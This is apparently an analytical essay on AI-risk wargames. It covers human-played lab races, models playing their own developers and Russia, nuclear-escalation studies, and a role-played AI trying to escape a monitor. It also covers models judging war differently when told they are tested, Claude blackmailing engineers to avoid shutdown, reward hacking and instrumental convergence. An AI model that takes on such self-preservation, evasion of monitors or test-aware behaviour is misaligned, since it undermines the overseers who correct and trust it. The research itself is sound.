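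The player did this openly, partly because of confusion about how secret actions worked. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. Alphabet's player later said the biggest mistake of the game was failing to act in secret or to win support first. With about two minutes left in the turn, one of the American players had realised what Alphabet was doing, but the team had already used both of its actions.

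### How much the rules decided

The game's design partly explains some of these results, such as governments struggling to keep up with companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, though that pace turned out to be more accurate than they had intended.

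The players' refusal to delay is harder to explain away, since they had a free choice. But by then they were several hours into a game that was about to end and that they could win by deploying. A team that waited might never find out what would have happened. A real company expects to exist the following year and to face the same regulators, customers and staff, so it has more reason than the players did to wait rather than gamble.

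The three facilitators who wrote the paper also helped design the game, ran it and judged what it had taught them. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They also exchanged lessons throughout, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks. They had written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, educated and well off, and largely from Europe and North America. Many were already interested in AI risk.

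The study also gives few counts, so readers can't check how many games it means by "most games" or "quite a few". Four of the games were for AI companies, but the study pools all the games, so readers can't tell whether people who work at such companies took the same risks as students and insurers did. It does report that players with technical backgrounds often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets.

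### Models that play their own developers

Language models can also play the companies. *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) presents an open-source simulation in which Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek. Each turn is a year. The companies can send each other short messages, then each reasons in writing and chooses up to two actions without seeing the others' choices. A company can buy computing power, speed up construction of power supplies and data centres in its country, invest money, build influence, publish a narrative that shifts somebody's values, weaken a competitor or lobby its government.

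Each company also has four values, scored from 0 to 100: how far ahead it plans, how open it is, how much risk it tolerates and how democratic it is. The developers asked a language model for the starting scores and adjusted some by hand. No score can change by more than five points a turn. The United States and China also have resources and values, but no model plays them.

Panels of Claude, GPT and Gemini act as umpires. Before each company acts, one panel reads the company's reasoning and checks that the plan fits its resources and values. The company can revise a rejected plan twice before it loses the turn. Afterwards, another panel gives the company an alignment score for its behaviour. The final score combines this with a resource score, in which computing power, capital and influence count about equally.

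The weights given to the two parts can decide who comes out ahead, as two invented companies show:

| Company | Resource score | Alignment score | Total if resources count for 80% | Total if alignment counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 80 | 56 | 74 |
| Reckless | 70 | 40 | 64 | 46 |

The models bought computing power and invested when resources had more weight, and were more honest with each other and more restrained when alignment had more weight.

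The developers ran the simulation dozens of times, for three turns each, and call the results preliminary. Claude improved most on its starting position, but no company finished with twice the score of the runner-up, which would have counted as a dominant win. DeepSeek kept becoming more open and more democratic than its assigned values suggested, and the developers aren't sure why. The world as a whole scored better in runs where the models exchanged messages.

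Claude's success is weak evidence about Claude and even weaker evidence about Anthropic. Claude, GPT and Gemini were on the panel that scored their own behaviour, but DeepSeek was not. Claude's improvement was also measured from a baseline that depended partly on another model's assessment of the company.

The rules also leave little room for a rogue lab. A company can hoard computing power and undermine its rivals, but it has no action for doing or skipping safety research, or for releasing a model that might be dangerous. The companies always told the truth about their actions. A model that tried to play a company that routinely ignores its admirable stated values might have its plan rejected as inconsistent, much as Van Riper's superiors told him that he was playing out of character.

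### Whether the model speaks for the company

The evidence suggests that a model's play reflects its instructions more than the character of the company that trained it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly models associated different companies with good things. The models strongly preferred whichever company matched the identity they had just been given. When told that they were a fictional model called Kingo, they preferred Kingo's fictional developer. Claude would therefore probably be loyal to OpenAI if told that it was GPT.

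Loyalty to the real developer seems much weaker when nobody assigns the model an identity. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test in which models read a post that tagged an AI company and then estimated the probability that language models would lead to general AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic. Two GPT models showed no such effect for OpenAI, and Gemini gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google.

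Models may also misunderstand the race they are in. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), models played companies that chose in each round between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The company in front at the end wins a prize, but its chance of losing everything rises with the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development. At the highest risk setting, that chance is 90% for a winner that always chose unsafe development and 45% for one that chose it half the time.

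The models could recall these rules well but track the state of the race poorly. Presenting the same game differently could change their choices, and models varied in how they responded to their opponents and to being ahead or behind. Anyone interpreting a model's move as its developer's strategy should first check that the model had correctly identified who was winning.

A good test of the open-source simulation would be to have the models swap companies. The behaviour would be coming from the role description if GPT played Anthropic much as Claude does, and from the model if each one kept its own style whichever company it played. Neither result would show what a company's executives would do, because a developer trains a model to be useful to customers and has no particular reason to teach it how the developer's board makes decisions.

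In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim for a similar method. In their simulation, AI models act as the strategy teams of fictional labs patterned on real ones, and divide a budget between research, safety and products. Spending less on safety makes incidents more likely, and no lab can see its own true capabilities. The simulation is mainly about how tests of AI models affect the market. Dave and colleagues treat its results as hypotheses for others to check, which seems the right use for model-run companies at the moment.

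### Is a rogue lab easier to play than a misaligned AI?

Someone playing a chief executive who is afraid of coming second can draw on ordinary human reactions, as Green and Armstrong's role-players could. Much of what a red cell wants to know about a human adversary is also available. AI companies publish their safety policies, their leaders give interviews, and former employees can describe what happened inside. There is also a record of the companies' lobbying. TIME quotes OpenAI's chief lobbyist warning the White House in March 2025 that the American lead over China was narrowing, which is the kind of argument a company player would need to make.

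Players have the least evidence about the conduct that makes a lab rogue, because a company that hides a dangerous result does not publish a record of how it decided to. They have to guess how such a decision gets made and who objects. A team of two or three people is also a poor model of a company with thousands of employees, any of whom might refuse to cooperate or call a journalist. The early version that Avin and colleagues described helped a little by splitting each company between a chief executive and a head of AI research. Lab heads in those games sometimes formed alliances of their own.

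Avin and colleagues also found that many people had some idea of what an American president cares about and can do, but not of what the head of an AI lab does. People fill such gaps with what they already believe. In the 43-game study, players generally played the companies as less responsible than either government, especially near the end. That may be a fair prediction, but players who already worried about AI companies would have played them that way whether or not it was accurate.

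Caricature can also make a character too good. One of the American players in the online game wondered afterwards whether the team had been modelling a real administration or an altruist who had infiltrated the government. Mowshowitz tried to avoid this when he played OpenAI in the AI Futures exercise, holding back on safety because he thought Sam Altman would. A player's confidence in a role is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that their mostly Western players were more comfortable in Western roles, but could not say that those portrayals were more accurate.

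Playing to win is probably a bigger problem than caricature. The same American player realised during the game that a Chinese victory was far better than everyone dying, but felt that acting on this would spoil a competitive game. A real executive might also take reckless risks to beat a rival, but for money, pride or fear of the rival's values rather than to meet an assigned victory condition. Observers can't easily tell which of these motives led a player to take such a risk, so facilitators have to ask in the debrief.

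Designers can reduce the temptation to ignore consequences on the last turn by hiding when it comes. The race game that Pham and colleagues used lasts at least five rounds and then has a one in five chance of ending after each round, so no company knows that it is making its final move. Intelligence Rising's slides give the length as four to six rounds, so by the fourth, players know the game may end before they face any consequences for their actions.

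## Language models as the adversary

A model that plays a foreign government is easier to judge than one that plays an AI company, because many people have spent their careers studying how that government behaves. After the National Security Institute's Arctic game of November 2025, the NATO defence attachés who had played against the AI and four specialists on Russia commented on how closely its behaviour resembled Russia's.

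### An AI that played Russia

The game began with a Russian drilling platform and its Northern Fleet escort anchored near Svalbard. Norway has exclusive economic rights in those waters, and NATO had to decide whether this was a business venture or a military encroachment. Fifteen attachés and senior officers from twelve countries represented their own nations. An ordinary version of ChatGPT played Russia, using a prompt that the National Security Institute wrote.

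The prompt gave numerical weights to Russian institutions such as the security services, with the largest weight for Putin's regime. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by the same amount if there was a diplomatic backlash. The prompt also included a penalty for escalation, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. ChatGPT had to take all of this into account and produce a single national decision each turn, with a short rationale.

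The game had five turns, each covering about a day. Both sides made their opening moves at the same time and then responded to each other, while the umpire added new developments and intelligence. The AI made the last move. In each turn the attachés had half an hour to reach a majority position. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, although individual countries could still act. The umpire checked the AI's moves for obvious mistakes but did not rewrite them.

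The AI's best moves divided its opponents. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, stopped exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. Some attachés wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared that NATO would lose the public argument. The attachés recognised this mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and limited military pressure from real Russian behaviour. They also found that the AI's speed kept them under constant pressure.

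The Russia specialists thought the AI was too sensible. It never made a nuclear threat, never tried to deal privately with another head of state, and never overreacted to a humiliation. Its operations also ran too smoothly for a state whose armed forces suffer from corruption and poor communication. It kept up steady pressure that sometimes seemed to have little to do with what NATO had just done. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which served no obvious Russian purpose.

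It also made factual errors. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland does not buy, and it cited a maritime convention to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone", though the convention does not provide for such zones, as the Latvian attaché pointed out. A human expert on Russia would probably have avoided both.

The experts gave these judgements as written comments, not scores, and no human team played Russia in the same scenario. So although they found much of the AI's behaviour plausible, the game does not show whether a human red cell would have done better. It is also unclear why the AI was so restrained. The institute suspects that models tend towards reasonable, consensus-style answers, but its prompt penalised escalation and did not describe how Putin takes risks, so ChatGPT may just have done what the prompt rewarded.

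### Models compared with human experts

An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), did compare models with people in the same game. It asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the American President in a fictional crisis with China. Chinese militia boats had surrounded an American carrier group near Taiwan, and an AI-enabled weapon later misfired and caused casualties. The teams could choose from 21 actions over two moves. Three OpenAI models then simulated whole teams playing the game, with 80 games for each set-up. Both the people and the models played the American side, so the study tested how well models imitate people but not how well they play an enemy.

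GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. The newer GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models did not imitate them better. The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices and less aggressive in others. In the first move, they chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to use the AI weapon for targeting.

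The simulated discussions were much less realistic than the choices. Team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to debate. Lamparth and colleagues called this "farcical harmony". They also described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, and then as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in what the team did. That would be a serious defect in a red cell, which has to represent one particular opponent.

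Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, got the opposite result with Snow Globe, a program in which language models can play a wargame, umpire it and analyse it afterwards. Two models led invented countries that wanted the same province. A "dove" had to avoid war at all costs, while a "hawk" had to pursue its country's aims even if that meant starting a war. Hogan and Brennen ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, four times with a dove and a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks.

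The results probably disagree because Snow Globe's personas were defined by goals. The hawk persona specified what to achieve and that war was acceptable. The sociopaths in the other study had an unpleasant temperament, but they still had orders from the President to protect American lives and avoid escalation. Models may follow a goal more readily than they act out a personality. This is only a guess, because the games also differed in other ways, including Snow Globe's open-ended moves.

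How well a model plays a persona also depends on which model is used. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral 7B, a small model, often drifted towards negotiation whatever its persona. GPT-3.5 did this less, and larger models generally captured personas better. The 2024 results may therefore be a poor guide to how well current models can stay in character.

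Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that any model will replace human players in open-ended games. A model has no grudge against the facilitator, doesn't forget things as people do, and has no personal sense of what is at stake if its country falls. These are good reasons to distrust a model playing Putin, but they may apply less to a model playing a misaligned AI, since a real one might also have a perfect memory and no grudges.

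### Does the model escalate, or the game?

ChatGPT played Russia too cautiously, but a few months later other models seemed far too warlike. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own, and then chose one of 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

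At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved conceding something, even when it was losing badly.

Panda and Reddie blame the texts that models are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a threat only deters if the other side believes it. Officials express their doubts in private, so models aren't trained on them.

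The escalation may instead come from the games themselves. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used their nuclear weapons.

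League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could write any move they liked, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list. League and Dawson say they don't know which of these differences mattered and that someone should investigate.

Payne's own results suggest that both explanations are partly right. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played a scenario about defending an alliance, they did nothing beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns of the same scenario. The difference must have come from the models or from chance.

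GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from one scenario to another. In games with no deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it always used them and won 75% of the time. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Still, a model that looks peaceful in one game can't be relied on to stay peaceful in another.

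Payne suspects that training explains GPT-5.2's usual restraint. Developers reward models for answers that people consider harmless, and this may have taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation until it faces certain defeat. Outsiders can't confirm this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

Some of the aggression came from the briefings. One profile described its leader as unpredictable, and Gemini cited that reputation as a reason for dramatic moves. The briefing for a rising power warned that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude quoted the line when it decided to press its advantage. The models were following their instructions at least as much as they were revealing their own preferences.

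In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for single decisions in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They used thousands of variations of the scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini recommended actual use most often, but only 1.9% of the time.

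A rare choice is more likely to occur at least once in a longer game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 32 decisions across both players. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.981³², or about 46%. Game length explains some of the gap between Jensen's figures and Payne's 95%, but probably not all of it. Payne's players were also trying to beat an opponent that was itself escalating.

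Jensen and colleagues found two other reasons for caution. When they asked a model the same escalation question five times, with the options in a different order, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models also recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea, even though the situations were otherwise identical. The models may have been predicting what North Korea would do, or repeating what people usually write about it.

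On this evidence, the design of the game seems to matter more than the choice of model, although both matter. Any report that a model is aggressive should therefore also state the model's goal, whether it had a deadline and how many times the researchers ran the game.

### A model told to escape

People who ask a model to play a misaligned AI normally tell it what goal to pursue, so their results raise the same problem. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) includes a wargame about OpenMind, a fictional company that has almost developed AGI. One model plays the company's AI and is instructed to gain trust and try to escape. Another plays a monitor that has to stop it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is the umpire.

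Each turn represents a month. The AI and the monitor each send the umpire five actions. The umpire combines them into one story, then tells each player what happened from that player's point of view. After five turns, the umpire decides whether the AI has escaped. Engels and colleagues played 50 games for each pairing of models.

They rated the results with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. Every model had one score for playing the AI and another for playing the monitor. The probability that the monitor wins is

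1 / (1 + 10^((A − M)/400)),

where A is the AI's score and M is the monitor's. If the two scores are equal, the monitor wins half the time. If the AI's score is 400 points higher, the monitor wins one game in eleven.

Models with more general ability were better monitors but hardly any better at escaping. Engels and colleagues still estimated that oversight in this game would succeed only 9.4% of the time against an AI whose general ability was 400 points above the first monitor's.

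One possible reason is that the models all played the AI in a similar way. The researchers had the umpire check the transcripts for eight broad strategies, and stronger and weaker models seemed to use a similar mix of them.

The umpire may have been a bigger problem. It kept reusing the same story elements, including a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, whom the AI tried to manipulate in 12% of the games. An umpire that tells similar stories each time may not reward an unusually good plan. Asking it to be stricter made little difference.

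The same study included a game about computer code, partly decided by automatic tests, in which more capable models won more often as the attacker. This suggests that the lack of this trend in the wargame may have had more to do with how the umpire judged success than with the models' abilities.

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play, so Engels and colleagues left it out. A refusal is hard to interpret because it can depend on how somebody asks. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study made the decision when it was a move in an academic board game. Leaving out models that refuse also limits the results to models willing to play a villain.

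Engels and colleagues warn that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. A model might describe a clever plan that it could not carry out, or play a harmless AI in a game and behave worse when it has real tools. The study also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, so it would be worth running the game again with current ones, ideally with several different umpires, to see whether stronger models still gain so little.

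### Disposition, fiction or obedience

A model that plays a rogue AI convincingly may be disposed to act that way in similar situations even when nobody asks it to. It may instead have recognised a familiar kind of story and continued it in the usual direction, or it may simply be following the prompt. The transcript could look the same in all three cases.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one part of the game at a time. In an example game, a model works for a company and learns from an email that the company plans to replace it. In the original version, the prompt tells the model to play an AI that wants to survive. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the model misbehaves in that version.

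| Change to the game | Disposition | Familiar story | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction to play such an AI | The model still misbehaves | It still misbehaves if the scene resembles a rogue AI story | It stops |
| Keep the instruction and the facts, but make the scene read like routine office work | It still misbehaves | It misbehaves less | It still misbehaves |
| Tell the model to play a loyal AI | It sometimes misbehaves anyway | It may misbehave if the plot seems to call for it | It stops |

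Real results would be messier, because more than one explanation can be true at once. Researchers would also have to run each version many times, since models often give different answers to the same input.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows that adding one sentence to a prompt can change models' judgments about war. Twenty models played a national leader and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin set each of five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to high or low, which gave 32 combinations. Every model rated each combination ten times, then repeated the ratings with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added to the prompt.

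Willingness to start a war fell in every model, and the average dropped from 20.7 to 7.3. Without the sentence, 17 of the 20 models gave the most weight to the chance of success. With it, 12 gave the most weight to civilian victims, mainly because the chance of success influenced them less.

The same method would work for a model playing a rogue AI. Researchers could vary whether the company plans to replace the AI, whether anyone would get hurt and whether the AI is likely to get caught. A model disposed to protect itself should respond mainly to the threat of replacement, while one that is following a story should respond more to dramatic details that don't affect its survival.

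If models behave better when told they are being tested, as Chupilkin's results suggest, they may also do so when they work it out themselves. A prompt that describes a wargame and assigns the model a role makes that fairly easy. Chupilkin cautions that the change in behavior does not prove deception, because a model may just be responding to what the sentence about testing seems to ask for.

The best evidence about disposition would therefore come from situations in which the model has a job, real tools inside a sealed test system, and no villain's role to play. Anthropic has run tests closer to this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Obedience explains this behaviour less well, because nobody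 had told the models to play a blackmailer. But the dilemmas were still fictional, and the models may have been repeating a very familiar story about an AI that threatens its makers to stay alive.

### What models learn from stories about bad AIs

Anthropic believes that Claude's blackmail attempts came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the researchers think Claude most likely learned the behaviour from science fiction. On this view, a model trained on enough stories about treacherous AIs may come to treat treachery as what an AI does in such a situation.

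Anthropic responded by writing more stories for training, in which fictional AIs face similar dilemmas, behave well and explain why. Earlier Claude models had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in some tests. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a blackmail rate of zero.

The improvement is impressive, but it doesn't prove that science fiction caused the problem, because good examples could correct a bad habit wherever it came from. The new stories also resembled the test, so a score of zero is weaker evidence about how the models would behave in quite different situations.

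A controlled experiment provides better evidence about the cause. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several language models from scratch and varied the amount of training text about AIs behaving well or badly. Models trained on more text about misaligned AIs behaved worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. The further training that developers normally use to make models helpful and safe weakened these effects but did not remove them.

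The experiment used models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), which is small compared with the leading commercial models. Tice and colleagues also used synthetic documents as the extra text and deliberately increased their share of the training data. The effect is real in small models, but its size in a large commercial model is therefore uncertain.

This matters for anyone who publishes a wargame, because the transcript may end up in the training text of later models. Model-run games can produce a lot of text. Payne's 21 games generated about 780,000 words of strategic reasoning, and the full results are online. The organisers of a single evening's game probably don't need to worry much, since they add very little to what people have already written about rogue AIs, but someone who runs thousands of automated games about escaping AIs and posts all the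 transcripts has more reason to worry.

Keeping transcripts secret would prevent other researchers from checking what happened and how the umpire ruled. A reasonable compromise is to publish them with a clear label, so that developers can leave them out of training. For nuclear strategy, Panda and Reddie suggest writing more about restraint and how to accept defeat, partly because models will read it. Organisers of AI exercises could do something similar by publishing the games in which the AI turned out to be trustworthy. A goal draw produces some of these games anyway, and they are often at least as interesting as the ones in which the AI takes over.

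## Whether anyone can play alien goals and superhuman ability

Anyone who plays a misaligned AI has to decide what an AI with unfamiliar goals would want to do, and then how something much cleverer than the player would do it. A player might understand the AI's goals but think of only clumsy ways to pursue them, or might carry out a brilliant plan that no such AI would want. The goals look easier to get right because, according to a well-known argument, a player doesn't need to know them exactly.

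### Different goals, similar plans

When people imagine a strange mind, they tend to give it human motives. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, repeats an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, about old science fiction magazines whose covers showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and didn't consider whether a giant insect would. An AI could be stranger than such an alien, which would at least have evolved and so would probably care about food, injury or its offspring. Bostrom can imagine an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

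Bostrom's orthogonality thesis argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If he is right, nobody can infer an AI's final goals from how intelligent it is.

The sand-counting AI would still have some familiar reasons for acting. It couldn't count anything after being switched off, it would count less sand if its developers changed its goal, and faster computers would help it count. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that a wide range of final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims. He lists survival, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals and acquire resources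 unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

A player who rolls a bizarre goal doesn't have to feel its appeal to play it. For the first few turns, an AI that wants to count sand would act much like one that wants to make paperclips. Both would avoid shutdown, discourage the company from retraining them and look for more computing power.

The final goal matters again when the humans want to negotiate. They could offer the AI that wants to count sand a beach and some cameras, and it might accept if fighting looked risky. They have no comparable offer for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. A player who treats every misaligned AI as a generic power-seeker would reject the offer of a beach without considering it.

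Bostrom's argument also helps answer whether an AI should regard a more powerful successor as itself. Software can copy itself and move between computers, so an AI with a goal in the outside world has little reason to care which copy survives, as long as something with the same goal carries on. Adler's roll was an exception because it made survival one of the AI's values in its own right, so Adler still had to decide what counted as surviving.

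### How much the shared aims predict

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, and Thorstad (2026) examines their proof in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The central idea is to count the futures that each choice leaves open. Suppose an AI can either shut itself down, which leads to one future, or enter a room from which it can reach any of three others. If its preferences were chosen at random, so that each future was equally likely to be its favourite, shutdown would be the favourite only one time in four. Most possible preferences therefore favour staying switched on.

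Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that counting futures this way reveals much about a real AI. He imagines adding a sealed "Dreamland" full of harmless futures, where the AI does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland held 96 of the 100 possible futures, then by this counting the AI's favourite would be there 96 times out of 100, and designers could make most AIs harmless by telling them about Dreamland. A clever AI would presumably see that counting sheep there is much the same as being switched off, in which case the number of futures isn't a good guide to what the AI would do.

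Developers also don't choose an AI's preferences at random. Thorstad points out that there are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, but he is still unlikely to harm her because of how he grew up. Decent training might similarly make an AI unlikely to cause harm.

In a wargame, though, the AI's goals are drawn at random, much as in the proof, except that people wrote the list. The AI will usually want to take over if half the entries are obsessive single goals, but usually won't if most are ordinary goals with one flaw.

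Thorstad's other objection is about how far an AI would go to get power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that an AI would permanently disempower humanity to get more power therefore has to show both that power is useful to the AI and that it cares little enough about everything else. A player whose card reads "maximise paperclips" will assume the second part, since the card lists no other goal. A card with several goals makes the player weigh power against something else, as Kwa's power-seeking AI with ethical limits had to.

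In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original argument. He measures an agent's power by the range of gambles it can choose among, where a gamble is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every gamble that another does, plus others, a rational agent never has a reason to prefer the narrower position. This argument applies fairly well to survival, because an AI that stays on can usually still choose to do nothing.

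But most real choices involve giving something up, and then nobody can say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney's proof works for any number of outcomes above two. In an example with ten possible futures, one position lets the AI rule out any one future, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other position lets it raise the chance of any one future to 25%, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. The table gives the AI's chance of a future it is happy with.

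| The AI's goals | It can rule out one future | It can favour one future |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with nine of the ten futures | 100% | 92% |
| Happy with only one | 11% | 25% |

An AI that mainly wants to survive is closer to the top row, since it would accept most futures. Its player might settle for a quiet veto over any decision to delete it. An AI that wants one particular world is closer to the bottom row and would want the power to steer events toward it. The two rolls lead to different plans in the middle of the game, even though both AIs could be described as power-seeking.

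Tarsney finds the argument most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would let an agent get whatever it happens to want. In a wargame, the AI is much more likely to have that chance in the last few turns than in the first few. The player therefore has the least theoretical guidance in the early turns, when the humans can still stop the AI.

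### When the aims conflict

Omohundro and Bostrom both expected AIs to improve themselves and to protect their goals. In the AI Futures game where every AI was misaligned and refused to build its successor, the AIs protected their goals at the expense of improving themselves. A successor with different goals would have been a threat to their own. Bostrom thinks that keeping one's goals is in a sense more fundamental than surviving.

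This defends the theory but makes it less useful to a player. If the same list of aims can explain both an AI that races to improve itself and one that refuses to, the player can't use the list alone to choose between them. The player also has to guess how well the AI could control a successor, how soon a rival will build one anyway, and how much delay would set back the AI's final goal.

Bostrom mentions other exceptions that players could use. An AI with access to reliable expert advice may not need to become cleverer itself. An AI might also change its final goal, for instance to keeping its promises, if other parties could verify the change and would then trust it enough to make a deal. He also warns that rivalry between powerful AIs, which is central to several of the games, complicates the reasons for seeking resources in ways that people don't yet understand well.

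The shared aims don't show whether an AI's goals are good or bad either. An AI devoted to human welfare also has to stay switched on and may want influence over who runs its company, as the AI did in the game where it stopped work until people it trusted were in charge.

### Getting back what the designers put in

A player who has read Omohundro and Bostrom will probably have the AI seek computing power and resist shutdown, because both predicted that an AI would. If someone then cites the game as evidence that AIs seek power, the argument is circular. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* observes that Bostrom urges humility about what a superintelligence would want but not about the means it would use. Players who follow him will be as confident about the means as he is.

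The designers also build their assumptions into the opening date, the pace of progress and the list of goals, and the umpire usually shares their views about what an AI could do. One participant in an AI Futures exercise distrusts such simulations because the designers have so much freedom to arrange the scenario. The same person was more impressed by a class in which students played through the same historical event many times, because the organisers could compare the results with what had really happened. Organisers of AI exercises will eventually be able to make the same comparison, but by then it may be too late to use what they learn.

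The effect of a single assumption can be large. Suppose that an AI ends up in control in 80% of games when it is misaligned and in 10% when it is aligned. If the goal draw makes it misaligned with probability *p*, the share of games that the AI wins is

0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*).

When the draw makes the AI misaligned two times in three, the AI wins 57% of games. When the draw makes it misaligned one time in three, it wins 33%. The difference comes entirely from the organisers changing the list used for the draw, since the players play the same way and the umpire makes the same rulings.

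Organisers can avoid this problem by reporting the results for misaligned and aligned AIs separately. Readers who disagree with the organisers about how common misalignment is can then use their own value for *p*. But organisers would need to run many more games than anyone has described in detail. Fifteen games with the first draw would include about ten with a misaligned AI. If the AI won eight of those, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate would run from about 44% to 97%. The 80% win rate would also still depend on the umpire's rulings, and playing more games would not correct a mistake that the same umpire makes every time.

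The circularity is less of a problem for results that the designers didn't build into the exercise. The AI Futures scenario gave the AIs the job of building better AIs, so the designers can't have planned the refusal. The players may still have brought the idea with them, because people who work on AI safety often worry about how to control a more powerful system. One way to test this would be to give the same goal card to people who have never read about the subject, such as poker players or trade union negotiators, and see whether their AIs seek power, hold back or do something else. If their AIs behaved like everyone else's, familiarity with AI safety writing would not be the reason.

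### Evidence about real models

Someone who plays a foreign general can study what real generals have written and done. For someone who plays an AI, the nearest substitute is the growing record of how real models behave. Kokotajlo joked in *The Treacherous Turn is finished* that umpires would soon begin by giving today's date and telling the players that they are the latest AI system and secretly misaligned. An umpire who did that could also give the players examples from this record.

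The folder would begin with the developer's published rules for its models, which work somewhat like an army's doctrine. Bostrom suggests that people can predict how a competently built AI will behave from who builds it and what they want it to do. A misaligned AI is one that didn't turn out as its developers wanted, so the player can learn from the rules only what the AI was supposed to be like.

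Records of training that went wrong would show how AIs tend to end up with goals their designers didn't intend. Thorstad describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for having few visibly dry tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head so it could no longer see any dry tomatoes, and stopped watering them. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests when keys were plentiful. These goals are close to the intended ones, less exotic than maximizing paperclips, and come from what the designers actually rewarded.

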